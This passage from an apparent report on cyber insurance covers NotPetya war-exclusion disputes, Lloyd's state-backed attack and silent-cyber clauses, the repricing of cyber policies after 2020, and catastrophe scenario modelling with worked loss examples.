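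They found support in older cases. Courts had applied war exclusions to a German submarine's sinking of the liner *Lusitania* and to a military flare that burned down a milk plant near Saigon, but not to ordinary accidents that happened because of a war, such as a collision between merchant ships in a wartime convoy.

Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, a law firm's criticism of the trial ruling, objects that NotPetya was an attack by one state on another, since Russia's military launched it against Ukraine. The exclusion also applied "in time of peace", which suggests that it did not require a war. The appeals court described the attack as wholly outside any armed conflict, which is questionable because Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. The trial judge's stronger reason was that insurers knew states carried out cyber attacks and could have changed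 the exclusion to mention them, but had kept virtually the same wording for many years. In the Pan American case, the insurers' failure to name a danger they knew about had also counted against them.

Many of Merck's insurers had settled before the appeal, leaving eight with $699 million in dispute. Those eight settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands in New Jersey, but courts in other states need not follow it.

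The food company Mondelez had claimed $100 million for the same attack. Brookings' *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance* reports that Mondelez's insurer, Zurich, refused the claim in June 2018 under an exclusion with almost identical wording. The two sides settled in the autumn of 2022, after the trial had begun in Illinois, so the court there never ruled on the exclusion. The settlement terms are also confidential.

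### What Lloyd's required

In August 2022 Lloyd's, a market in which groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance, told its syndicates to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, which cover only cyber losses. The requirement took effect on 31 March 2023 (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). Each policy had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function. It also had to make clear whether it covered computers outside the impaired state, and set out how the parties would decide which state was responsible for an attack.

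The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the market's underwriters, published four model exclusions in late 2021 and revised them in 2023. Under the revised versions, a state is impaired if an attack has a major detrimental effect on its security or defence, or on its functioning through damage to essential services such as banks, hospitals and utilities. The wording gives no figure for "major". The American terrorism exclusion of 2001 used a threshold of $25 million in insured damage. That threshold was crude, but anyone could check whether it had been met once the claims were in.

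Insurers later wrote many versions of their own, so Lloyd's sorted them into types. Turk (2024), then the market's chief underwriting officer, listed the types in *State backed cyber attack wordings*. The table shows how four of them treat losses from state-backed attacks.

| Type | Limited attack outside war | Attack that impairs a state: losses inside it | The same attack: losses elsewhere | Attack as part of a war: losses in the warring states | The same attack: losses elsewhere |
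|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 2 | covered | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| 3 | covered | excluded | covered | excluded | excluded |
| 4 | covered | excluded | covered | excluded | covered |

A further type of exclusion replaces the test of significant impairment with tests of whether the state responded with force and whether the attack broadly damaged infrastructure. From July 2024, Lloyd's barred new cyber insurance policies that had no adequate exclusion. From January 2025, it also barred Type 4 exclusions and extended both bans to reinsurance. Syndicates that want to cover cyber attacks in a conventional war must now do so expressly, for example in a separate product.

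Under a Type 3 exclusion, a claim like Merck's would depend on whether NotPetya was part of a war between Russia and Ukraine. If it was, the insurer would owe nothing for damage from the state-backed attack in any country. If it was not, the insurer would still owe for damage to computers outside Ukraine, even if the attack had severely impaired Ukraine. The outcome could therefore depend on the meaning of "war", which was also one of the main disputes in the Pan American case.

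### An attack with disputed authorship

Suppose malware shuts down country A's banks and hospitals and spreads to country B, which keeps functioning. No war is under way. A company with computers in both countries loses $60 million in A and $40 million in B. A's government blames a foreign state, and B's government says the evidence is inconclusive.

If criminals were responsible, none of the exclusions in the table applies and the insurer owes the full $100 million, subject to the policy's other terms. If a state was responsible, the insurer owes nothing under a Type 2 exclusion and $40 million under Type 3. Proving that a state was responsible would therefore save the insurer $100 million under Type 2 and $60 million under Type 3. Covering losses outside the impaired state reduces the amount that depends on who was responsible.

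Under the first model exclusions, the main evidence for attributing an attack was the finding of the government of the country where the affected computers were located. An insurer using Type 2 would have had strong evidence for the losses in A but no such evidence for the losses in B, although the same malware caused both. It could also have withheld payment while waiting for a government to decide. The 2023 versions dropped the waiting rule. One set requires both sides to consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence is available, including official findings, and another set omits any rule on attribution. The insurer must still prove that the exclusion applies. King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for “state backed cyber-attack* stresses the same burden where no government has assigned responsibility.

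An insurer may struggle to meet that burden even when it is right. In a civil case it normally has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, so a consultant's "very likely" would be enough if the court believed it. But attackers can disguise a state operation as crime, as they did with NotPetya's ransom demand, and the best evidence may belong to intelligence services that will not release it. The British tribunal that reviews terrorism certificates can hear secret evidence, but ordinary courts generally cannot do so in insurance disputes.

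Official findings also come slowly and for political reasons. The American and British governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. If a government blames a foreign state for an attack, its own companies may lose their insurance cover, much as certifying a small terrorist attack can hurt American policyholders who declined terrorism cover.

Large companies buy cover from many insurers, and Clifford Chance warned that policies from Lloyd's might not match those written elsewhere, although Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the exclusion. Some syndicates thought the rule made them uncompetitive, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, a later review, describes many different versions in use. A company with a programme like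 Merck's could therefore be covered for an attack by some of its insurers but not others. The Merck ruling gives courts little help with the new wording, because the judges interpreted an older exclusion and did not decide who carried out the attack.

Lloyd's accepts that not all state-backed attacks threaten the whole market, and that other events can. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) had proposed two separate exclusions, one for cyber catastrophes above a certain scale, whether caused by a state, a criminal or a malfunction, and a narrower one for war. With these exclusions, insurers in the example above would not need to prove who wrote the malware, but the company would lose cover for a criminal attack on the same scale. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

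## Cyber losses hidden in ordinary policies

Merck claimed for most of its NotPetya losses under property policies, not cyber insurance. Many ordinary policies covered cyber losses without anyone having decided that they should. Insurers use the term "silent cyber" for cover that exists because a policy neither grants nor excludes cyber losses.

### A factory whose policy does not mention malware

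Suppose a factory has an "all risks" property policy that excludes war but not malware. An intruder breaks into the factory's control system and switches off the cooling on a furnace, which starts a fire that stops production for three months. Because no exclusion applies, the insurer owes the cost of the fire and usually the lost income too.

If the intruder only wipes the factory's files, it is less clear whether the policy pays, because the insurer and customer can argue about whether lost data is a physical loss. The insurance broker Aon distinguished these cases in a report described in Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021). Aon called cover "unintended" if the policy does not address cyber risk, so the insurer and customer dispute any claim. It called cover "unpriced" if the insurer implicitly accepts the risk but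 charges nothing for it, typically because an attack causes something the policy covers, such as a fire.

Other policies can also cover cyber losses. A marine policy that pays for collisions may pay whether the helmsman erred or someone tampered with the navigation system. A crime policy may cover theft by computer as well as by physical break-in, and ransomware can lead to claims on kidnap and ransom insurance. Liability insurers may have to defend a company whose faulty software harms its customers, or directors whose shareholders sue them after an attack.

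Property insurers set their prices from past fires, storms and breakdowns, and malware had caused almost none of these. In *Cyber underwriting risk* (Moulder, 2016), a letter to insurers' chief executives, Britain's insurance supervisor reported that aviation underwriters used no cyber exclusions because they considered the risk zero or minimal. Property underwriters admitted that one attack could cause many losses, but had done little to price it. According to Intelligent Insurer's *LMA report finds widespread use of cyber exclusions in many classes*, less than 3% of conventional contracts at Lloyd's in 2017 expressly included cyber risks.

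Even after a loss, insurers might not have corrected the price. They later told the supervisor that their claims departments had trouble recognising silent cyber claims. If staff record a fire started by malware only as a fire, the insurer never builds a loss record for malware.

### Excluding a date, then data

Insurers first excluded a computer fault from many kinds of policy in the late 1990s. Programs often stored only the last two digits of the year, and nobody knew how many would fail when 99 became 00. According to the Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*, the feared claims threatened the survival of an American insurance industry of under $400 billion. ISO, which later drafted the terrorism exclusion, wrote year 2000 exclusions for property, liability and several other lines.

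The property exclusion applied to losses from any computer's failure to handle dates, even if the computer belonged to another firm. FindLaw's *The Insurance Industry Responds to the Year 2000 Threat* reports that most states approved it. The liability exclusions also covered advice, inspections and repairs connected with the problem. According to Rough Notes' *PF&M Companion*, ISO also wrote endorsements that let insurers sell back limited cover for liability.

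Some regulators resisted. The Texas Department of Insurance did not accept ISO's filings for commercial property, crime and two other lines. The Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) required insurers to assess each customer separately before applying the liability exclusions, and did not allow them to exclude a customer that had shown its systems were ready. This approach suited the Year 2000 fault, which had a known cause and date and which companies could test for in advance, but it would not suit cyberattacks, because no company can show that it will never suffer one.

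The year 2000 exclusions did not apply to other computer failures. In January 2001, London insurers introduced two clauses, NMA 2914 and NMA 2915, that excluded virus losses but still covered any fire or explosion a virus caused. IRMI's *The End of Computer Virus Coverage as We Know It* attributes the clauses' spread to reinsurers, who had stopped supporting virus cover in property policies. Insurers maintained that they had never meant to cover viruses, because a virus did not cause "physical loss or damage".

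American liability insurance pays for damage to other people's tangible property, which raised a similar question about whether data counts. A customer could argue that a computer without its data is as useless as a burnt one, while an insurer could answer that nobody can touch data. Insurers increasingly settled the question in the policy wording. One form described in PropertyCasualty360's *Information Security Protection Endorsement* (2015) states that electronic data is not tangible property. A 2014 liability exclusion quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Untested in Battle* removes coverage for claims over lost, corrupted or inaccessible data.

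Such wording determines who pays for the factory's wiped files, but it doesn't affect cover for the burnt furnace, which is tangible property under any definition. Insurers whose wording addressed only data were therefore still exposed to the larger loss.

### NotPetya and the property insurers

The Carnegie Endowment estimates the total cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at $10 billion. PCS, a unit of Verisk that estimates the insurance industry's losses from catastrophes, put the insured part at more than $3 billion. Verisk's 2019 analysis *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* attributes about 85% of that to property policies that had not expressly granted cyber cover. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* reports another PCS estimate of just under $3.3 billion, about 90% of it "silent", meaning that it fell on policies that did not expressly cover cyber losses.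 On either estimate, policies sold as cyber insurance bore less than half a billion dollars.

A few companies account for most of the total. Artemis attributes about $2 billion to Merck, of which $1.75 billion was silent, and about $1 billion to three others. The $1.75 billion is the full limit of Merck's property policies. If its property insurers owed only the loss that Merck claimed, less the deductible, the industry's loss would fall to about $2.8 billion, but 88% would still be silent. "Silent" is also an imperfect label for Merck's loss, because its policies mentioned damaged data but did not mention malware as a cause of loss.

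Verisk estimates that the earlier WannaCry malware attack, in May 2017, cost $4 billion, of which insurers covered only $50 million to $60 million. It attributes insurers' higher losses from NotPetya partly to the victims, which were larger companies whose property insurance covered business interruption. Even so, Verisk's *PCS Global Risk Loss Report 2017* lists Maersk and FedEx among the companies with large NotPetya losses and no cyber cover.

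NotPetya also showed how slowly silent claims can appear. Two years after the attack, shareholders sued FedEx over the damage to a subsidiary. By then, FedEx's losses had grown from an initial $300 million to about $1 billion, and Verisk calculated that the industry's loss would rise by more than 30% if insurers had to pay the full $1 billion.

### Two supervisors' demands

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, had raised the problem in Moulder's letter seven months before NotPetya. He warned that silent losses would grow as attacks became more common and better known, because insurers would find it harder to argue that they had not meant to cover them. The airline insurers had already lost with that argument in the Pan American case.

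The Prudential Regulation Authority issued its formal expectations in *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* on 5 July 2017, eight days after the attack. It told insurers to reduce unintended exposure and suggested that they cover the risk explicitly and charge for it, exclude it, or cap it. An insurer could still provide the cover without charging for it, but only if its board had confirmed a full assessment of the possible losses. Boards also had to review unintended exposure at least once a year and test it against events as rare as one in 200 years.

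A survey in May 2018 showed how little insurers knew about their silent cyber exposure. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019), a follow-up letter from the PRA, reported that firms' estimates for property, marine, aviation and transport insurance ranged from zero to the full limits of their policies. Differences between their customers explained some of this range, but much of it probably reflected different views of the same risk. Some firms thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major natural catastrophe in the United States. Most expected their reinsurance to cover such losses, although not all could show why. Firms blamed competition, pressure from brokers and a lack of data. The PRA told them to produce action plans by the middle of 2019.

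Lloyd's then set a stricter rule for its market. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) required every policy to either grant or exclude cyber cover, for accidents as well as attacks. The rule applied from 1 January 2020 to 19 classes of property business, including marine, energy and terrorism, and then to liability and reinsurance in stages during 2020 and 2021. Where local law prevented a change of wording, syndicates had to count the policy as covering cyber losses when they added up their exposure.

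The Lloyd's rule dealt with Aon's first problem but not its second. An insurer that expressly granted cyber cover and charged nothing for it would comply, because Lloyd's required only clear wording.

### What the new clauses remove and give back

In November 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association published two model clauses for property insurance, LMA 5400 and LMA 5401 (reproduced in Seaman 2020, *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure*). Both exclude any loss that a "cyber act" or a "cyber incident" causes directly or indirectly, even if other causes contributed. A cyber act is malicious or unauthorised, and a cyber incident is an error or a failure. Both clauses also exclude the cost of measures to contain an attack, so a factory that shut down as a precaution would have no claim for its lost income.

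LMA 5400 then restores two kinds of cover. The insurer pays for a fire or explosion that results directly from a cyber incident, provided no cyber act was involved. If an insured event damages a computer or disk, the insurer also pays to repair or replace the equipment and to copy the data from back-ups, but not to recreate data that was not backed up. LMA 5401 restores no cover. The table applies the clauses to the factory, using the comparison with the older wording in *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020), a guide by the broker BMS.

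| Event at the factory | NMA 2915 (2001) | LMA 5400 (2019) | LMA 5401 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault starts a fire | covered | covered | excluded |
| Malware starts a fire | covered | excluded | excluded |
| Malware wipes the files | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| An ordinary fire destroys a server, and the factory copies its data from back-ups | covered | covered | excluded |

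The second row is the main change because it removes cover for the most expensive loss. Under LMA 5400, a whole fire claim can depend on whether malware or a mistake caused the fire. Unlike the war exclusions, the clause does not require anyone to identify the attacker, but the evidence of the cause may be in a control system that the fire destroyed.

The definitions also cover much more than hacking. A "computer system" includes any microcontroller, whoever owns it, and an error in operating one is a cyber incident, which seems to include a mistake by an AI system. Read literally, the clause means the insurer owes nothing if a faulty control chip lets a boiler run dry, unless a fire or explosion follows. Insurers have long loss records for broken boilers, so the clause, like ISO's first terrorism exclusion, removes some losses they could price along with those they could not.

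An older marine clause, CL380, clearly excluded cyber attacks but left room for argument about accidents. When a policy covers war, one replacement, LMA 5403, treats attacks and accidents in the opposite way from LMA 5400. The insurer pays if an enemy breaks into a ship's systems and fires a weapon, but not if a computer error fires it.

The clauses are only models, and Davison, in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses*, told the association's members that they were free to amend them. Another London trade body published its own pair of clauses, which differ mainly in whether they exclude indirect losses as well as direct ones.

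### Who lost cover

Most insurers chose to exclude cyber losses. *Silent Cyber*, a guide for buyers, attributes this to the short timetable at Lloyd's and to fear that one event could cause many claims. By 2026 the choice depended heavily on the kind of insurance. For ordinary commercial property policies on the open market, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) lists only LMA 5400 and LMA 5401. For employers' liability and American workers' compensation, it lists only clauses that grant cover. As with terrorism after 2001, building owners lost protection while injured workers kept it.

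Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage*, a broker's guide, reports that most property policies now contain cyber exclusions, usually at least as strict as LMA 5400. The losses they exclude are rare, but attackers once took over the control systems of a German steel mill, and the government reported massive damage to the plant. A mill with LMA 5400 in its property policy would need separate cover for that damage, and in 2020 few cyber policies paid for physical damage. Under LMA 5401, a company that loses data in an ordinary fire can also be left without cover for the data, because the property policy excludes it and, BMS warns, cyber policies do not cover fire.

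Insurers now sell back some of the cover that cyber exclusions remove. BMS described policies that do this, but they usually left out accidents and lost data and paid only after the property insurer had refused the claim. Beazley's *When cyber incidents cause physical damage* (2026) describes an addition to the firm's cyber policy that covers damage such as fires and ruined machinery. Both firms profit when buyers worry about the gap in cover, but the exclusion clauses confirm that it exists. Insurers that sell this cover know they are carrying the risk and can charge for it.

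American insurers have been less strict about fire. ISO introduced cyber exclusions for commercial property in 2020 and later for small businesses, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Businessowners Cyber, Data Privacy and Electronic Data Endorsements Analyses Part Two* (2024). The farm version covers fires and explosions even when malware causes them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *FP 10 20 06 25 Cyber Incident Exclusion Analysis* (2025). A British factory insured under LMA 5400 would not have this cover.

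### The exposure that remains

Insurers can still leave cyber losses unmentioned in some policies. Lloyd's accepted that policies covering only earthquake, flood or windstorm were already clear, because they pay for the named event whatever caused it (Lloyd's Market Association's *Provision of coverage clarity in respect of cyber exposures* (2021)). A flood policy could have to pay if hackers opened the gates of a dam, as Artemis has also suggested. Lloyd's treated directors' liability insurance the same way in September 2021, the Lloyd's Market Association told its members, because it pays for a director's wrongful act whether or not a cyber event was involved. FedEx's shareholders had brought that kind of claim. Customers with these policies know what is covered, but insurers may still be charging nothing for the cyber risk.

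The Lloyd's rule does not bind insurers elsewhere. New York's regulator warned in February 2021 that silent cyber risk could exist in many kinds of policy, even at insurers that sold little or no cyber cover. In October 2021, Aon's estimate for property insurers was $12.5 billion, about four times the insured loss from NotPetya. Insurance Post's *PRA flags climate change and silent cyber in Dear CEO letter* (2022) reports that the PRA raised the subject again in January 2022. The PRA's 2017 expectations were still in force in 2026.

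Clauses are still changing too. A September 2025 version of the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber and Data Exclusion* (2025) removes all cyber losses from Canadian liability policies. Insurers that use such wording rely on courts to apply it as written, but the judges in the Merck and Pan American cases read the exclusions narrowly. Until a large claim tests the new clauses, an insurer that counts its excluded exposure as zero may be underestimating it.

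## How cyber insurance was priced, and repriced after 2020

While property insurers were covering cyber losses unintentionally, other insurers had been selling cyber cover since the late 1990s. These insurers charged for the risk but had hardly any claims on which to base their prices.

The first cyber policies were a form of professional liability insurance suited to software and media firms. According to *Mandating Zero Trust Architecture as a Condition of Cybersecurity Coverage*, a law journal article, they mainly covered online media and errors in data processing. FDD (2019), a Washington research institute, describes them as narrow, with low limits. In the early 2000s insurers added cover for a policyholder's own lost income and for the cost of defending itself against regulators.

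The market grew slowly, and American premiums were still below $1 billion in 2012. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a third of American companies had some cyber cover a few years later. Close to half of firms in health care, technology and retail had it, but barely 5% of manufacturers did. Merck and Mondelez, the best-known NotPetya claimants, were manufacturers that claimed on property policies.

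### Prices without claims

State-licensed insurers in the United States must file their policy wording, application forms and rates with the state's regulator. Romanosky and colleagues read 235 of these filings, made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The four losses that policies covered most often were all costs of cleaning up after a breach, such as notifying the people affected. About a third of policies covered ransom demands, and almost half excluded them.

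Slides by Romanosky and colleagues, published by the US Federal Trade Commission, quote insurers explaining their rates. One said it had analysed "the rates of the main competitors". Another took its loss trend from ten years of fiduciary insurance, which covers people who manage pension and benefit plans. A third borrowed its charges for higher limits from a professional liability product. If insurers copy one another's rates, similar prices across the market are not evidence that the prices are right.

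The simplest filings, meant for small businesses, charged every customer the same. One assumed that 0.20% of customers would suffer a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800:

expected loss = 0.20% × $49,800 = $99.60

premium = $99.60 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $153

The insurer took the two inputs from industry and academic reports. The 35% is a profit load, a share of the premium the insurer does not expect to pay out in claims. The insurer added no separate charge for the possibility of one attack hitting many customers at once, which the earlier worked example showed can matter far more than the expected loss.

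For larger firms, insurers started from a base rate and multiplied it by several factors. In the tables on the slides, a company with $200 million of assets pays $7,000 for the first $1 million of cover. Raising the limit to $5 million multiplies this by 2.987, and being in health care multiplies it by 1.20, which gives about $25,100. In another insurer's filing, the factor was 0.80 to 0.90 for a company that had an information security policy and reviewed it every year, and 1.10 to 1.20 for a company that did neither. The limit therefore affected the price much more than this measure of security did.

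Insurers learned about security mainly by asking the applicant. The questionnaires that Romanosky and colleagues read had a median of 26 questions. They covered in detail the personal data the applicant held, but few covered its technology, and only one included a question about how much it spent on security. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) show that ISO, which supplies rating data as well as standard wording, had incident records without loss amounts, so it estimated the amounts from the number and type of data records exposed. That approach suits data theft, but ransomware can shut down a company that holds little personal data.

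### The losses of 2020 and 2021

In 2017 the average loss ratio of the 20 largest American cyber insurers was 32.4%, below the normal target of 40% to 60%. It then rose every year until 2020.

| Year | Premiums of US insurers | Average premium per policy | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.03 billion | $677 | 35.3% |
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | $683 | 44.6% |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | $685 | 66.9% |
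| 2021 | $4.83 billion | $1,288 | 66.4% |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | $1,856 | 45% |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | $1,659 | below the 2024 figure |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | $1,621 | 48.7% |

The premiums and the loss ratios up to 2021 come from NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2022) and *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers, 2023) reports the 2022 ratio from the broker Aon. The 2023 and 2024 ratios are derived from figures by the rating agency AM Best in Reinsurance News. The three sources may not calculate the ratio in the same way, and the average premium mixes large policies with small additions to other policies.

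The average premium barely changed in 2020 while the loss ratio rose by half, so losses per policy must also have risen by about half. NAIC attributes the losses mainly to ransomware, including the income victims lost while their systems were down. An insurer paid the largest ransom then known, just under $40 million.

The loss ratio fell in 2022 because premiums rose, while claims probably did not fall. Insurers earned $3.6 billion of premiums in 2021, so a ratio of 66.4% means roughly $2.4 billion of claims. Earned premiums for 2022 were probably a little under $6 billion, so a ratio of 45% means about $2.6 billion of claims.

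### What changed at renewal

Ayers reports that insurers began raising rates in the fourth quarter of 2020, by 15% to 50% according to industry reports. In 2021 total premiums grew by 75% while the number of policies fell by 7%. The average price rose by 48% for cyber-only policies and by 62% for cyber cover sold as part of a wider package.

Insurers that had offered limits of $10 million to $25 million a few years earlier often cut them to between $1 million and $3 million in 2021, even for existing customers. A firm that wanted its old limit had to buy several policies. If a firm had paid $10,000 for a $5 million limit and then paid 48% more for a $3 million limit, its price per million dollars of cover rose to about two and a half times the old price.

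Insurers also set sublimits for ransomware, capping those payouts below the policy's overall limit. Some added coinsurance, under which the customer pays a fixed percentage of each loss. Suppose the firm's new policy had a $1 million ransomware sublimit and 50% coinsurance. After a $1.6 million ransomware attack, the insurer would pay $800,000. Under the old policy, it would have paid the full $1.6 million less the retention.

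Underwriters looked harder at applicants' security and at the suppliers with access to their systems. They typically demanded, among other things, multi-factor login, which requires a code or device as well as a password. The NAIC warned that customers would probably have to keep more of the risk.

Reinsurers limited how much cover insurers could offer. Insurers passed on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, which were reluctant to take more because of ransomware and the danger of one event causing many claims. Cyber reinsurance is still concentrated, with the five largest reinsurers writing about 62% of premiums and the ten largest 87%. If a few of them left, many insurers would have to offer less cover.

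Cyber insurers stayed in the market in 2021, whereas terrorism insurers had withdrawn after September 2001. Ransomware caused many separate claims each year, so cyber insurers could see within months that they were charging too little and roughly by how much. Terrorism insurers had been unable to estimate the shortfall.

Many insurers also moved to surplus lines, a part of the market where they do not have to file their rates with states in the same way. Surplus lines' share of American insurers' cyber premiums rose from 27% in 2019 to 61% in 2024. The move gave insurers more freedom to change prices and terms, but filings like those Romanosky and colleagues studied now cover a minority of the market.

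### Pandemic or poor pricing

Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the COVID-19 pandemic, which few institutions had foreseen. Attackers exploited people's anxiety and their reliance on official announcements, which were easy to fake, and the sudden move to home working opened gaps that IT departments were not ready for. He argues that cyber insurance has otherwise been soundly priced overall. Loss ratios stayed on target in 2017 despite WannaCry and NotPetya, and they returned to their earlier level after the 2020 and 2021 losses.

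For the sceptics, he cites a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that uses lessons from cybersecurity to discuss the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance. On this view, the jump in losses and the hurried price rises that followed are signs of weak underwriting.

There is some evidence for each side. Home working probably helped attackers, and even in the worst years the average loss ratio stayed well below the 90% that Trout treats as a sign of underpricing. However, the ratio was already rising before the pandemic. At Lloyd's, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projected an eventual loss ratio of 129% on policies sold in 2019, up from 37% on those sold in 2015. If insurers sold the 2019 policies evenly through the year, only about a third of the cover fell after February 2020. If the first two-thirds had produced the American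 ratio for 2019, the rest would have needed a ratio of nearly 290% to reach 129%. The pandemic is unlikely to explain all of that, although the 129% is a projection and Lloyd's customers differ from the American average.

Trout also says that premiums have returned to pre-pandemic levels, but NAIC's figures show that the average premium in 2024 was more than twice that of 2019. Insurers got back to their old loss ratio by charging much more for less cover, so the old price must have been too low for the risk as it turned out. NotPetya in 2017 doesn't show that they had priced catastrophes well either, because most of the insured loss fell on property policies.

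Trout accepts that sound pricing in total is weak evidence that insurers charge each customer the right price. He also attributes part of the line's profits to exclusions and sublimits.

Individual insurers' results suggest that underwriting skill is hard to detect. In 2021, loss ratios among the 20 largest groups ranged from −0.5% to 130.6%. Fifteen of those groups were also in the top 20 in 2024, and the correlation between their ratios in the two years is only about 0.1. Berkshire Hathaway went from the lowest ratio in the group to 85.7%, while AXIS went from 105.2% to 26.7%. An insurer that could reliably pick safer customers should do well more consistently. This is only weak evidence, though, because a single large claim can swing one year's result and several of these insurers changed their business between the two years.

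### Whether insurance improved security

There is some evidence that customers became safer after the repricing. NAIC's 2022 report says that ransomware losses became less frequent as policyholders improved their security, which made reinsurers less reluctant. But no one tested the new requirements against a comparison group, and attackers' choices and the end of lockdowns could also have reduced claims.

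Other assessments are less favourable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) finds that most policies encourage customers to manage the consequences of an attack. FDD (2026) told the American government in a public comment that cyber insurance was failing to improve security behaviour. These assessments fit the earlier filings, where cover for clean-up costs was most common and better security earned only a modest discount.

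There is little evidence on which precautions reduce claims, apart from the Dutch finding that backups make victims less likely to pay ransoms. The broker newsletter Lion Specialty reports that 87% of ransomware claims in 2025 started with remote access, the systems that let staff log in from elsewhere. Insurers can use that figure to decide which systems to examine, but not to estimate how much safer a well-protected login makes a firm, because it covers only firms that were attacked.

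Lion Specialty also reports that one criminal group caused 40% of ransomware claims, and that 60% of its victims had leading software for detecting intruders on their computers. The 60% figure alone does not show whether the software works, because that depends on what share of all customers had it. If 60% did, the software made no difference to their risk, but if 90% did, customers with it were attacked one-sixth as often as those without it. An insurer can work this out only if it records the precautions of customers who never claim as carefully as those of customers who do.

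### The market in 2026

American cyber premiums came to $7.5 billion in 2025, up from $7.1 billion, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). AM Best attributes most of the increase to one insurer, Beazley, moving business from an offshore company to an American one. Fitch, another rating agency, instead saw real growth, with premiums up nearly 11%. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports Fitch's estimate that the number of policies rose by about 34%.

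Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices fell in the first quarter of 2026, the eighth quarter in a row with cuts. Terms had also loosened, as customers asked for higher limits and lower retentions. The *2026 Cyber Insurance Market Outlook* from the broker Gallagher describes a steadier market, with mostly flat prices and less competition for health care customers.

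Losses are rising at the same time. The loss ratio reached 53% in 2025, its first time above 50% since the ransomware surge. Claims by third parties, such as customers suing over stolen data, have risen 30% and take longer to settle, so insurers will not know the final cost of recent policies for years.

Insurers' costs can rise even when claims become less frequent. At Chubb, the largest American cyber insurer in 2024, claims from large companies fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to about 10 in 2025, as Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports. The average claim nearly doubled, so the cost per policy rose by roughly a third.

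Insurers now also have to consider attacks by AI systems. Trout and colleagues note that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. They doubt that insurers can follow the usual approach with AI, offering a little cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate.

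By the summer of 2026 there was little public sign that insurers had changed prices or wording in response. The first-quarter price cuts came before the announcement, but AM Best reported at the end of June that prices were still falling, and faster than before. Fitch said that AI was making underwriting more complex, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026), but still considered the market profitable. Insurers may be right to wait, since software makers can use similar models to find and fix flaws first. They may also be waiting for claims, as they did before the repricing of 2021.

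Insurers have less room for error than they might think. If claims per policy rose by half, as in 2020, the 2025 loss ratio of 53% would become about 80%. If prices had also fallen another 10% by then, it would be about 88%. Most cyber policies last a year, so insurers could correct their prices within about 12 months, as long as the new attacks led to a steady stream of separate claims.

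## Cyber catastrophe scenarios and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

Cyber insurers learn about ordinary claims within months, but they get no such warning of a failure that hits thousands of customers on the same day. No failure of this kind has yet been large enough to threaten their capital. Insurers estimate these losses with scenarios, describing an event in detail and calculating what they would owe under their existing policies.

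### From one failure to a total

A modeller first picks a single point of failure, meaning a product or supplier that many insured firms depend on, such as a cloud provider, an operating system or an email service. The modeller then counts the customers that rely on it, assumes how long the failure lasts and applies the terms of each policy. For malware that spreads by itself, the modeller counts the firms running the vulnerable software.

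Suppose an insurer has 1,000 cyber policies, and 300 of the customers run their main systems at one cloud provider. While the provider is down, each of the 300 loses $50,000 of income an hour. The policies have a waiting period, a number of hours at the start of an outage for which the insurer owes nothing. Each customer then bears a retention of $100,000, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit of $1 million. If the outage lasts 24 hours and the waiting period is 8 hours:

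claim per customer = (24 − 8) × $50,000 − $100,000 = $700,000

total = 300 × $700,000 = $210 million

| Length of outage | Total with an 8-hour waiting period | Total with a 12-hour waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $30 million | nothing |
| 24 hours | $210 million | $150 million |
| 72 hours | $300 million | $300 million |

Lengthening the waiting period from 8 to 12 hours eliminates the cost of the half-day outage and cuts the cost of the day-long outage by 29%. It does not reduce the cost of the three-day outage, because every affected customer reaches the policy limit either way. An insurer worried about long outages has to lower its limits or insure fewer customers of the same provider.

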